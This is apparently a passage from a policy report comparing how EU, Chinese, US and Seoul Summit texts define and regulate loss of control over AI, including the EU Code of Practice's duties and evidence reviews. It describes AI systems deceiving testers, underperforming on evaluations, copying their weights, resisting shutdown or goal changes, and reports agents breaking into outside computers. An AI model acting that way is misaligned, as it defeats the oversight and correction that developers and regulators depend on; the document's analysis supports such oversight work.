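A recital in an EU regulation cannot create duties the way an article can. The European Court of Justice held in *Case C-162/97* (1998) that the preamble to an EU act, which contains the recitals, "has no binding legal force" and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the act's provisions.

Courts still consult recitals when an article is unclear, to work out what the legislators wanted. For example, a developer might refuse to test whether its model would evade oversight, arguing that Article 3 does not mention this. The European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, could cite recital 110 as evidence that the legislators had such risks in mind when they wrote "safety" and "society as a whole". It could not accuse the developer of breaching the recital itself.

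According to the *Recital 114* page of law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk should evaluate them, particularly before first putting them on the market, including through adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Providers should also identify and reduce the risks and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules on general-purpose models, including those for models with systemic risk, did not apply until 2 August 2025, according to law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

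### The Seoul ministerial statement

About seven weeks before the EU published the Act, ministers had already agreed on more specific language at the AI Seoul Summit. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), dated 22 May, they recognised that severe risks could come from a frontier model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting "without explicit human approval or permission".

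The word "propensity" improves on Executive Order 14110, which covered only what a model can do. Testing for capability alone would miss a model that often tries to deceive its testers but fails, even though its attempts are a sign of misalignment. The ministers also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly agentic systems, which can carry out long tasks by themselves.

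The wording of their examples might not cover a deliberate release, such as a criminal telling a model to copy itself across the internet, because a human would have approved the copying. The focus on evasion also leaves out passive loss of control.

The ministers gave evasion of oversight about as much prominence as chemical and biological weapons, with a paragraph on each. They could cite existing treaties and a UN Security Council resolution on weapons, but they had no treaty to cite on oversight and noted instead that governments needed more empirical data on agentic systems. The safeguard they suggested, "the capacity for meaningful human oversight", comes close to restating the problem, since the worry is that a model will evade oversight.

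They also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This plan was the statement's most practical element, but it was a political commitment that no country could compel another to keep.

The EU and 27 countries, including the United States, endorsed the statement. China took part in the meeting but did not endorse it. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the UK Government, which co-hosted the meeting, reports that China attended in person and joined the discussions on AI safety, but does not list it as a signatory. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also includes China among the participants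 but not among the countries that adopted the text. The Independent also reported that China did not sign.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, by contrast, wrote that Chinese representatives and companies at the summit signed "ministerial and business statements", but the official lists are better evidence. The mistake may come from a separate set of safety commitments made in Seoul by 16 companies, some of them Chinese, according to the British press release.

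None of these sources explains China's decision. The statement also covers human rights, intellectual property and cooperation between AI safety institutes, so China could have objected for reasons unrelated to loss of control. The organisers had also invited China only to the ministerial meeting, as they had at Bletchley, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The vaguer Bletchley phrase remained the wording that China, the United States and the EU had all endorsed.

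### China's Framework 1.0: an AI that seizes control

TC260 published version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) on 9 September, less than four months after Seoul. It describes the risk more bluntly than anything the ministers had written. The committee wrote it to implement the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which had asked developers to keep AI under human control without describing what might go wrong.

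TC260 filled that gap with an entry on active loss of control, headed "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It warns that an AI could acquire external resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

A tester could look for most of these behaviours, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness. An AI could also resist shutdown without being self-aware, so including self-awareness makes the entry easier to dismiss as science fiction. TC260 does not say whether an AI would have to show all of these behaviours or only some. It also does not explain why an AI would seek power, and the entry does not mention training that goes wrong or unintended goals.

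The official English text uses the words "loss of control" elsewhere, in an entry on AI in areas such as finance, energy and traffic. There TC260 means loss of control "caused by improper use or external attacks". A self-driving car that swerves because it was hacked would be an example. As with *shikong* in Framework 2.0, searching only for this phrase would miss the entry about an AI seizing power.

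#### Its place in the list

The entry on uncontrollable AI is the last of 26. TC260 classes half of the risks as inherent in the technology and half as coming from its applications. It puts uncontrollable AI under applications, as the last of three "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The entry would fit better among the risks from models and algorithms, because an AI that copies itself and seeks power is not an application that anyone chose.

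TC260 may have listed the risk last for reasons other than its importance. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) points out that the committee sorted risks by type and did not grade them by severity. The heading also includes the words "in the future", so the committee may have simply listed existing problems first.

Only one of the 26 entries is about an AI escaping human control, and it is one sentence long. By a rough count, six entries are about cybersecurity, five about data, and five about false, harmful or manipulative content. The cybersecurity entries range from stolen algorithms to automated attacks. Those on data include illegal collection, poisoned training material and staff typing work secrets into a chatbot. One entry on content covers threats to "ideological security", which has no counterpart in the Seoul statement.

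#### The countermeasures

TC260 ends the framework with a table that matches every risk to technical countermeasures. The table lists five for improper content and poisoning in training data, and one for uncontrollable AI: AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical information infrastructure, should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures".

Emergency controls would help if a hospital's AI malfunctioned and staff could still switch it off, but they would help much less against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. The measure also covers only key sectors, while the behaviour TC260 describes could begin in a developer's laboratory or a consumer app.

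Other parts of the framework are relevant, although the table does not connect them to this risk. TC260 asks developers to produce "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" so that value and ethical risks remain controllable. The framework lists uncontrollable AI as an ethical risk, so this instruction arguably covers it. But the same sentence begins with bias in models and training data, so "alignment" here may mean little more than getting a model to express acceptable values. TC260 also calls for research on making AI explainable, partly to prevent harm from its "unintended decisions".

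The advice to organisations that use AI in key sectors is more practical, and the Seoul statement has no equivalent. These organisations should keep AI under human authorisation and control, avoid relying on it completely for decisions, and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A power company that kept staff who could balance the grid by hand, for example, would have some protection against passive loss of control.

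All of this is guidance, which TC260 phrases with "should" and does not back with penalties. It suggests that China register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", but does not specify the threshold.

### The US National Security Memorandum: tests for autonomy

On 24 October 2024, Biden issued the separate policy on AI and national security that Executive Order 14110 had called for. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) mostly concerned keeping the United States ahead in AI and using it for defence and intelligence, but one section covered risks from the models themselves. It directed the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, to build a lasting capacity to test frontier models before release. The tests were to cover risks related to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and other areas as appropriate.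 The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risks.

The memorandum also set a first task. Within 180 days, the institute was to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, to find out whether they could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- accelerate the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"; or
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities.

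The list therefore included autonomy but did not name loss of control. The two are different, since a system can work alone for days and still stop as soon as someone tells it to. "Malicious behavior" is also ambiguous. It could mean a model acting against its operators or a case of misuse, such as a fraudster's tool that runs without supervision. The last capability resembles the item on training other models in the EU's recital 110, but it is narrower because it covers only models that are themselves dangerous.

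Autonomy received less follow-up than weapons and hacking. The institute had to publish guidance for developers on measuring capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons and to automated cyber operations, but not on measuring autonomy. The White House also told the National Security Agency to build classified tests for cyber threats and the Department of Energy to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. The public text gave no agency a similar assignment for autonomy, though the memorandum's classified annex could contain one.

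A later section lists nine kinds of risk from the government's own use of AI, such as privacy harms, poor performance and leaks of classified training data. The closest to loss of control is "automation bias", where staff trust a system's output too readily. None of them involves a system that resists correction. The memorandum's call for a "responsible human chain of command and control" concerns who is accountable for military decisions, so it does not recognize loss of control as a risk.

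The definitions provide stronger evidence. The memorandum defines AI safety to include reducing harm from the "unintended behavior of AI models", which comes close to describing misalignment. It also adopts the definitions in Executive Order 14110, including the one for dual-use foundation models, which gives the example of a model that evades human control through deception. The memorandum's own wording only implies the risk, which is named in the executive order.

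Federal agencies had to carry out the president's instructions, but testing was voluntary for companies and "subject to private sector cooperation". The memorandum created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court. Shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Shaw (2025) noted in *The National Security Memo on AI* that the new president could rescind the memorandum on the first day.

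Trump revoked the executive order that day but left the memorandum in place, so for more than sixteen months it relied on definitions from an order that no longer applied. A new memorandum replaced it on 5 June 2026, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum calls for "robust, steerable, controllable" systems.

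### The four texts on the two scales

The AI Act needs two rows, because its article and its recital differ in both wording and force.

| Text | Level of wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement, 22 May 2024 | Named | Political statement |
| EU AI Act, Article 3, published 12 July 2024 | Absent | Basis for enforceable duties from August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, recital 110 | Named | Not binding, but helps courts interpret the articles |
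| China's Framework 1.0, 9 September 2024 | Named | Guidance |
| US National Security Memorandum, 24 October 2024 | Implied | Instructions to federal agencies; voluntary for companies |

Article 3 is rated "absent" because a general reference to "safety" does not count. None of the texts is rated "defined". The Seoul statement comes closest because it lists ways a model might evade oversight, but it gives no criterion for when people have lost control of the model.

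Framework 1.0 describes the danger most explicitly because it is the only one of the four in which an AI tries to take control from people. The Seoul wording would be more useful for designing tests, as it covers both capability and propensity and does not depend on self-awareness. The AI Act has the most legal weight, but to use it against loss of control, a regulator would first have to show that the risk fits a definition that does not mention it.

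## 2025 and 2026: The EU defines loss of control and attaches duties to it

A year after the AI Act, the EU defined loss of control in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose whether to sign. Independent experts drafted the code over nine months, with comments from AI companies and civil society, and it came out on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter is for companies whose models pose a systemic risk, and its first appendix describes the risks they must examine.

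### What counts as loss of control

The appendix singles out four systemic risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Loss of control covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the appendix in full.

Because of the word "or", losing any one of the three abilities meets the definition. A company that could still switch a model off but could no longer correct its behaviour through retraining would have lost the ability to modify it. The word "reliably" lowers the threshold further, since a stop command that works nine times out of ten is not reliable. Read literally, the definition would cover almost every chatbot, because chatbots occasionally ignore instructions.

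A rule of interpretation prevents this by requiring signatories, in cases of doubt, to read the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition requires a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. The wiped company database that Stix and colleagues used as a test case fits the Code's wording, but a single incident of that size is therefore probably too small to be systemic.

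The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, but the Code's does not. The Code lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among six characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, but not among the three essential ones. If an AI agent spread through several hospital networks and ignored its operators for a weekend before engineers shut it down, the incident could meet the EU definition but probably not the international one.

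The lower threshold is better for regulation, because an authority that had to wait for permanent loss of control would have nothing left to enforce. But the lower threshold also increases the risk that governments use the same term for different events.

The definition also refers to a "model", while most worrying scenarios involve a model connected to tools, memory and the internet. The chapter applies only to providers of models, not to AI systems as such. However, signatories recognise that they should consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it, so testing the model alone would not be enough.

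### Misalignment as a cause

The definition is followed by a list of sources from which the risk "may emerge". Misalignment with human intent or values is first, followed by self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking behaviour, and autonomously creating or improving AI.

Misalignment is therefore a possible cause of loss of control, not a fifth systemic risk. Another part of the appendix lists it among "model propensities", or tendencies, alongside discriminatory bias, "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI systems. Developers must also consider whether misalignment could cause other risks. For example, a model that flatters its users against its developer's wishes might manipulate them.

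The Code separates intent from values, which the Bletchley Declaration did not do. It would treat a model that follows its developer's instructions perfectly but disregards fundamental rights as misaligned with human values. Like the Declaration, the Code's definition doesn't specify whose intent matters. A reporting duty partly makes up for this, because signatories must tell the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, which principles a model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. Regulators can then compare the model's behaviour with its developer's stated intent.

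The listed causes are also easier to test than the self-awareness in China's Framework 1.0. The Code's example of self-reasoning is a model's ability to detect whether it is being evaluated. It defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including deliberately underperforming on a test to undermine oversight. A tester can look for both without deciding whether the model is conscious.

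All the listed causes concern the model's capabilities and behaviour. Passive loss of control, where people gradually stop supervising a system that works as intended, could also fit the definition, because the list only gives sources from which the risk "may" emerge. The level of human oversight appears elsewhere in the appendix as a source of systemic risk. But a company that used only the list beside the definition could easily overlook passive loss of control.

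### What a signatory must do

A signatory first writes a safety framework describing how it will manage systemic risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must then complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. The signatory decides whether most risks are systemic by applying the Act's criteria, but it must always treat loss of control and the other three specified risks as systemic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the rule as a duty to assess these four risks in every case.

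The next step is to develop scenarios. For example, a company might describe how a model that writes code for the company's developers could copy itself to an outside server, and what access the model would need. The Code doesn't set a minimum number of scenarios.

The company then tests the model's capabilities and propensities with methods that are at least state of the art. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities and minimise the chance that it deceives them. They need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The company combines the results with other evidence to estimate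 the probability and severity of harm, and may express the estimate as a label such as "moderate".

The company must set criteria before it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For loss of control, these must include measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. Making propensities optional is an odd choice, because the first listed cause of loss of control is a propensity. A company could put two models in the same tier because they are equally capable of disabling their monitoring software, even if only one of them ever tries.

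The larger weakness is that companies choose their own tiers. The Code does not specify how much ability to evade oversight is too much. A company must justify its limits to the AI Office and add a safety margin for errors in testing, but two companies could reach opposite decisions about identical models and both claim to have followed the procedure.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It may also have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Suggested safeguards include monitoring the model's outputs, releasing it in stages, making its reasoning easier to inspect and countering its ability to undermine other safeguards. Security rules treat the model as a possible insider threat, like a disgruntled employee, and require measures such as isolated computing environments to stop it copying its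 weights elsewhere. The suggested safeguards do not include a tested shutdown mechanism, although the definition of loss of control includes the ability to shut a model down.

The company explains its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, including the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

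Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

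None of these deadlines is specific to loss of control. If a model resisted shutdown for an hour and caused no harm, none of them would clearly apply. The company might have to treat the event as a near miss, which can be a reason to review its framework and update its report, but it would not have to notify anyone within days.

### A voluntary Code and binding duties

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. According to the European Commission (2025), providers can rely on the Code's Safety and Security chapter to meet these obligations. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

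The Code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory had completed every step and still broken the law, for example because its tests were poor. A company can also depart from the Code without breaking the law if it meets the Act's requirements by other means.

The Commission evidently expects non-signatories to consider loss of control too, although the term does not appear in the Act's articles. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, and mentions "AI acting outside human control" as a recent public concern. A court could still reject the Commission's reading of the Act.

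The definition therefore rates as "defined" on the wording scale. Legally, the Code is guidance, although it is unusually close to an enforceable duty because it explains how to meet one.

Euronews (2026) reports that most leading Western AI labs signed the Code. The early signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the duties on loss of control, and objected to the rules on copyright. No major Chinese developer was among the signatories that the Commission listed in August 2025, but Chinese companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU still have to follow the Act.

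The number of companies the duties should cover is less certain. The chapter's chairs wrote that they had assumed about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced models.

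### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Officials may also request technical records, question staff and order changes, JURIST reports in *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

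The Digital Omnibus, a simplification package the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not postpone these powers. Its AI provisions mainly sought to delay deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The package also sought to make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider built the underlying model. By August 2026 the Office was enforcing the Act's transparency rules and prohibitions for such systems. This could help with loss of control, because the same officials can examine both a company's model and the agent built on it.

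The Office has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe before the new powers took effect, reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone.

Enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. The Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some providers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients, and that some developers received no request because they had already been in close dialogue with officials.

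OpenAI and Anthropic were under particular scrutiny because their agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

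On 9 October the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on what the European Commission calls "incidents of loss of control of models". That description is consistent with the Code, under which a loss of control can be temporary.

The incidents also exposed a gap in the law. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act does not cover testing, because it exempts models still in research or development. Signatories to the Code recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. The Commission's best argument may be that some of the tested models were versions of products already on sale, since the Code generally counts versions with fewer safeguards as part of the same model.

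*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has said the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents. If the lawyers are right, that is too optimistic, because the exemption would apply during testing, one of the most dangerous stages, when developers often give their newest models difficult tasks and few safeguards.

The Act is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. According to the same article, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems. The Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

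### Weak evidence and the case for acting anyway

The EU imposed these duties before anyone had systematically assessed the quality of the evidence for the risk. The review by Uuk and colleagues, which judged loss of control "weakly plausible", appeared only in October 2026. Three of the researchers independently scored each of its 19 studies on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

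An "insufficient" score on any of the three questions made a study's evidence "speculative". If most scores called for caution, the evidence was weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether it pointed towards the property or away from it. Most of the properties roughly match causes listed in the Code:

| Cause listed in the Code | Closest property in the review | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
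| Misalignment | Reward hacking; goal misgeneralisation | Both weakly plausible |
| Deception | Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Resistance to goal modification; power-seeking | Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Self-reasoning | Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |
| Self-replication | Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Self-improvement; creating or improving AI | None | Not assessed |

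Reward hacking means exploiting a flawed training signal, and goal misgeneralisation means learning the wrong goal from correct examples. The review also rated agency and persuasion as weakly plausible.

Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with six assessments pointing towards the property and one against. In several of the experiments, however, researchers had strongly prompted the model to pursue a goal, so it may have been playing a role. Only two studies covered autonomous replication, and they contradicted each other. The judgement on goal misgeneralisation depended on one study.

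The overall verdict of "weakly plausible" is approximate, because it summarises separate findings and the researchers did not calculate how the properties combine. It also depends on how strict the scorers were. With stricter scoring, only strategic deception remained weakly plausible, while more generous scoring raised deception and agency to "highly plausible". The researchers favoured influential studies, which probably over-represent striking positive results. They looked only at active loss of control, so the verdict does not apply to people gradually handing over decisions.

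Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to give the risk proportionate attention, without dismissing it or taking resources from risks with stronger evidence. They recommend testing how models behave when given a reason to deceive, since asking models about themselves may only show what they have memorised. They also call for more realistic tests, independent evaluators and monitoring after release.

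They argue for acting under uncertainty because loss of control could be irreversible, while better research can improve weak evidence. Waiting for proof could also mean acting too late, because evaluations lag behind the newest models and the most realistic tests of dangerous behaviour may be too risky to run. The Code's drafters reasoned similarly when they included the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

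Uuk and colleagues suggest that regulators adjust the evidence they expect according to the type of risk, but if the standard fell low enough, no result could count against the risk. Their finding on situational awareness shows that evidence can count against it. Taking precautions against loss of control also leaves the AI Office's small staff less time for better-documented dangers.

Weak evidence is a good reason to require testing and incident reports, which produce better evidence at moderate cost. It is a weaker reason to keep a model off the market, which the Code also requires when a company judges the risk unacceptable. That judgement depends on tests, and the Code requires test results to carry over to real use ("external validity"). This is the quality the reviewed studies most often lacked, and Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for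 the most dangerous properties.

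## 2025: The US AI Action Plan, and what states and Congress wrote

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had named loss of control as a risk, in January 2025, the same year the EU defined the term. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses the word "control" mostly for exports. But California and New York passed laws that require AI developers to report some losses of control, and two senators introduced a bill that defines the term in seven parts.

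### The revocation, the Paris summit and CAISI

Trump revoked the order on 20 January, the first day of his new term, ending developers' reporting duty and the definition that mentioned evasion of human control. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) later said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This objection concerns regulation and does not show whether officials had considered the risk of AI evading human control.

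In February the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. China and the EU signed it. Vice President JD Vance argued at the summit that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

The US refusal to sign is weak evidence of its position on loss of control, because the statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI and hardly touched on that risk. The signatories praised the earlier summits but did not repeat the Bletchley language on control or the Seoul language on evading oversight. China and the EU therefore accepted nothing new about loss of control by signing, and the United States did not withdraw any earlier endorsement.

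The change at the AI Safety Institute matters more, because the institute tests models. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new priorities. Its national security evaluations were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to look for backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. The new priorities did not include autonomy, but it stayed on the institute's list of tests for another year under President Biden's memorandum of October 2024.

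The word "demonstrable" also sets a standard that is hard to meet for loss of control. A tester can show directly that a model writes working attack code, but can rarely show that it would escape its developer's control in real use.

### What "control" and "alignment" mean in the Action Plan

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025) describes its contents as nonbinding policy goals. They fall under 30 headings, from power grids to biosecurity. A search of the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws and policies, shows how officials used the words most likely to signal a concern about loss of control:

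| Word | What the passages are about |
|---|---|
| Control | Mostly export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment; twice, access to restricted government data; four times, research on AI systems |
| Alignment | Whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points; whether allies match US export controls |
| Deception | Does not appear |
| Autonomous | Drones, as a product for American factories; a military testing ground |
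| Unpredictable | Does not appear, though one passage mentions a "lack of predictability" |
| Interpretability | Research into how AI models work |

The passage on Chinese models comes closest to the technical meaning of "alignment", since it concerns whose aims a model serves. But a Chinese model that repeats official positions may be doing exactly what its developer intended. The White House worries that the model is aligned to the wrong party. The verb "align" also appears in passages on electricity markets, job training and international codes of conduct, none of which concerns how a model behaves.

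Nearly all the risks that the White House does name involve a hostile person or state. It says the most powerful systems may pose "novel national security risks", and its main examples are cyberattacks and CBRN weapons or explosives. CAISI is to work with developers to evaluate American models for these dangers. It is also to assess foreign influence and security weaknesses that could arise when Americans use an adversary's AI. Other passages cover fake evidence in court, criminals who want to make pathogens, and attackers who corrupt training data.

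In the section on foreign AI, CAISI is to consider "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. The phrase could mislead a reader because it sounds like an AI turning on its operators. If a Chinese supplier had hidden a function in a model that an American utility uses, the utility might lose control of the model to the supplier, but the model would be working as its maker intended.

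Two more broadly worded passages could cover loss of control. In its introduction, the AI Action Plan calls on the government to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". It later recommends planning for AI failures to minimize disruption to critical services. Both passages are broad enough to include an AI that ignored its operators, but also ordinary failures such as a software update that crashed a hospital's scheduling system.

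### Did the White House drop the risk or turn it into research?

All four research uses of "control" are in a section on "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". According to that section, developers poorly understand how frontier systems work internally and often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the systems' behaviour hard to predict, so advanced AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

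The AI Action Plan recommends three steps. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, would run a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, "AI control systems" and resistance to hostile inputs. A national research plan would prioritise the same subjects. Several agencies would also organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

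The Action Plan's omissions support the view that the White House dropped the risk. Executive Order 14110 had mentioned deception and self-replication, and the United States had endorsed the Seoul statement on models that evade oversight. The plan contains none of that language, and the evaluations it assigns to CAISI do not cover autonomy. Five days after publication, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, listed interpretability and model behaviour among the "high-stakes gaps" it said the plan overlooks (AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025)). Since one of the plan's 30 headings is about interpretability, the criticism makes more sense as a complaint that research is not enough, because AEI wanted more active federal involvement in these areas.

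Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, read the plan almost the opposite way. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* treats a call for "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. That overstates the importance of one section that names no sum of money. But the research could help with loss of control. If scientists could read a model's aims from its internal workings, those aims would be much harder to hide.

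The phrase "AI control systems" also gives this reading some support. Safety researchers use "AI control" for methods that keep a system safe even if it is misaligned and tries to bypass its safeguards. For example, a weaker but trusted model might check a stronger model's code before anyone runs it. A DARPA programme on control in this sense would prepare for the danger that the White House does not mention. But officials did not define the phrase, and "use control" more naturally means limiting who can use a system, or for what.

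The plan is best read as keeping the tools but changing the reason for them. A military engineer who fears that a model will misidentify a target and one who fears that it will conceal its goals would both want better interpretability, but only the first fear appears in the plan. Similarly, DARPA could satisfy the recommendation on robustness by working only on protecting image recognition from doctored pictures, without studying models that resist correction. The plan therefore rates as "implied", because it contains a possible remedy but does not describe the danger.

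### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. The act has applied since 1 January 2026.

California legislators warn of catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Their examples are AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Like the governments at Bletchley, they separate misuse from problems of control, but they use the plain term "loss of control".

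The duties depend on a definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
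- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The last item specifies whose control matters, which the Bletchley Declaration did not. In California, it can be either the developer's or the user's. A model that obeyed its developer but ignored the hospital using it could qualify if the harm was large enough. The word "evading" suggests that the model does something to escape, so this part of the law probably doesn't cover passive loss of control.

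SB 53's list of "critical safety incidents" includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A single injury is enough, compared with the threshold of 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk. However, legislators did not define "loss of control". If a frontier model directed a warehouse robot that struck a worker, lawyers could argue over whether anyone had lost control of the model or it had merely made a mistake.

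Another kind of incident, which does not require injury, occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count, so researchers can look for it without having to report each case they find.

This leaves a gap. If a model copied itself to a rented server and ran there for a week without hurting anyone, that would not be a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". The company would have to report it only if the model had deceived the company in the process and the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice leave a similar gap.

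Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that Executive Order 14110 used for most models. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, in which they choose their own thresholds, as in the EU.

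California's law goes further than the AI Act in one respect: the framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The duty therefore applies to models before they go on sale. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will see little of them. From 2027 the state must publish an annual report on incidents, but with anonymised and aggregated information.

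### New York's RAISE Act

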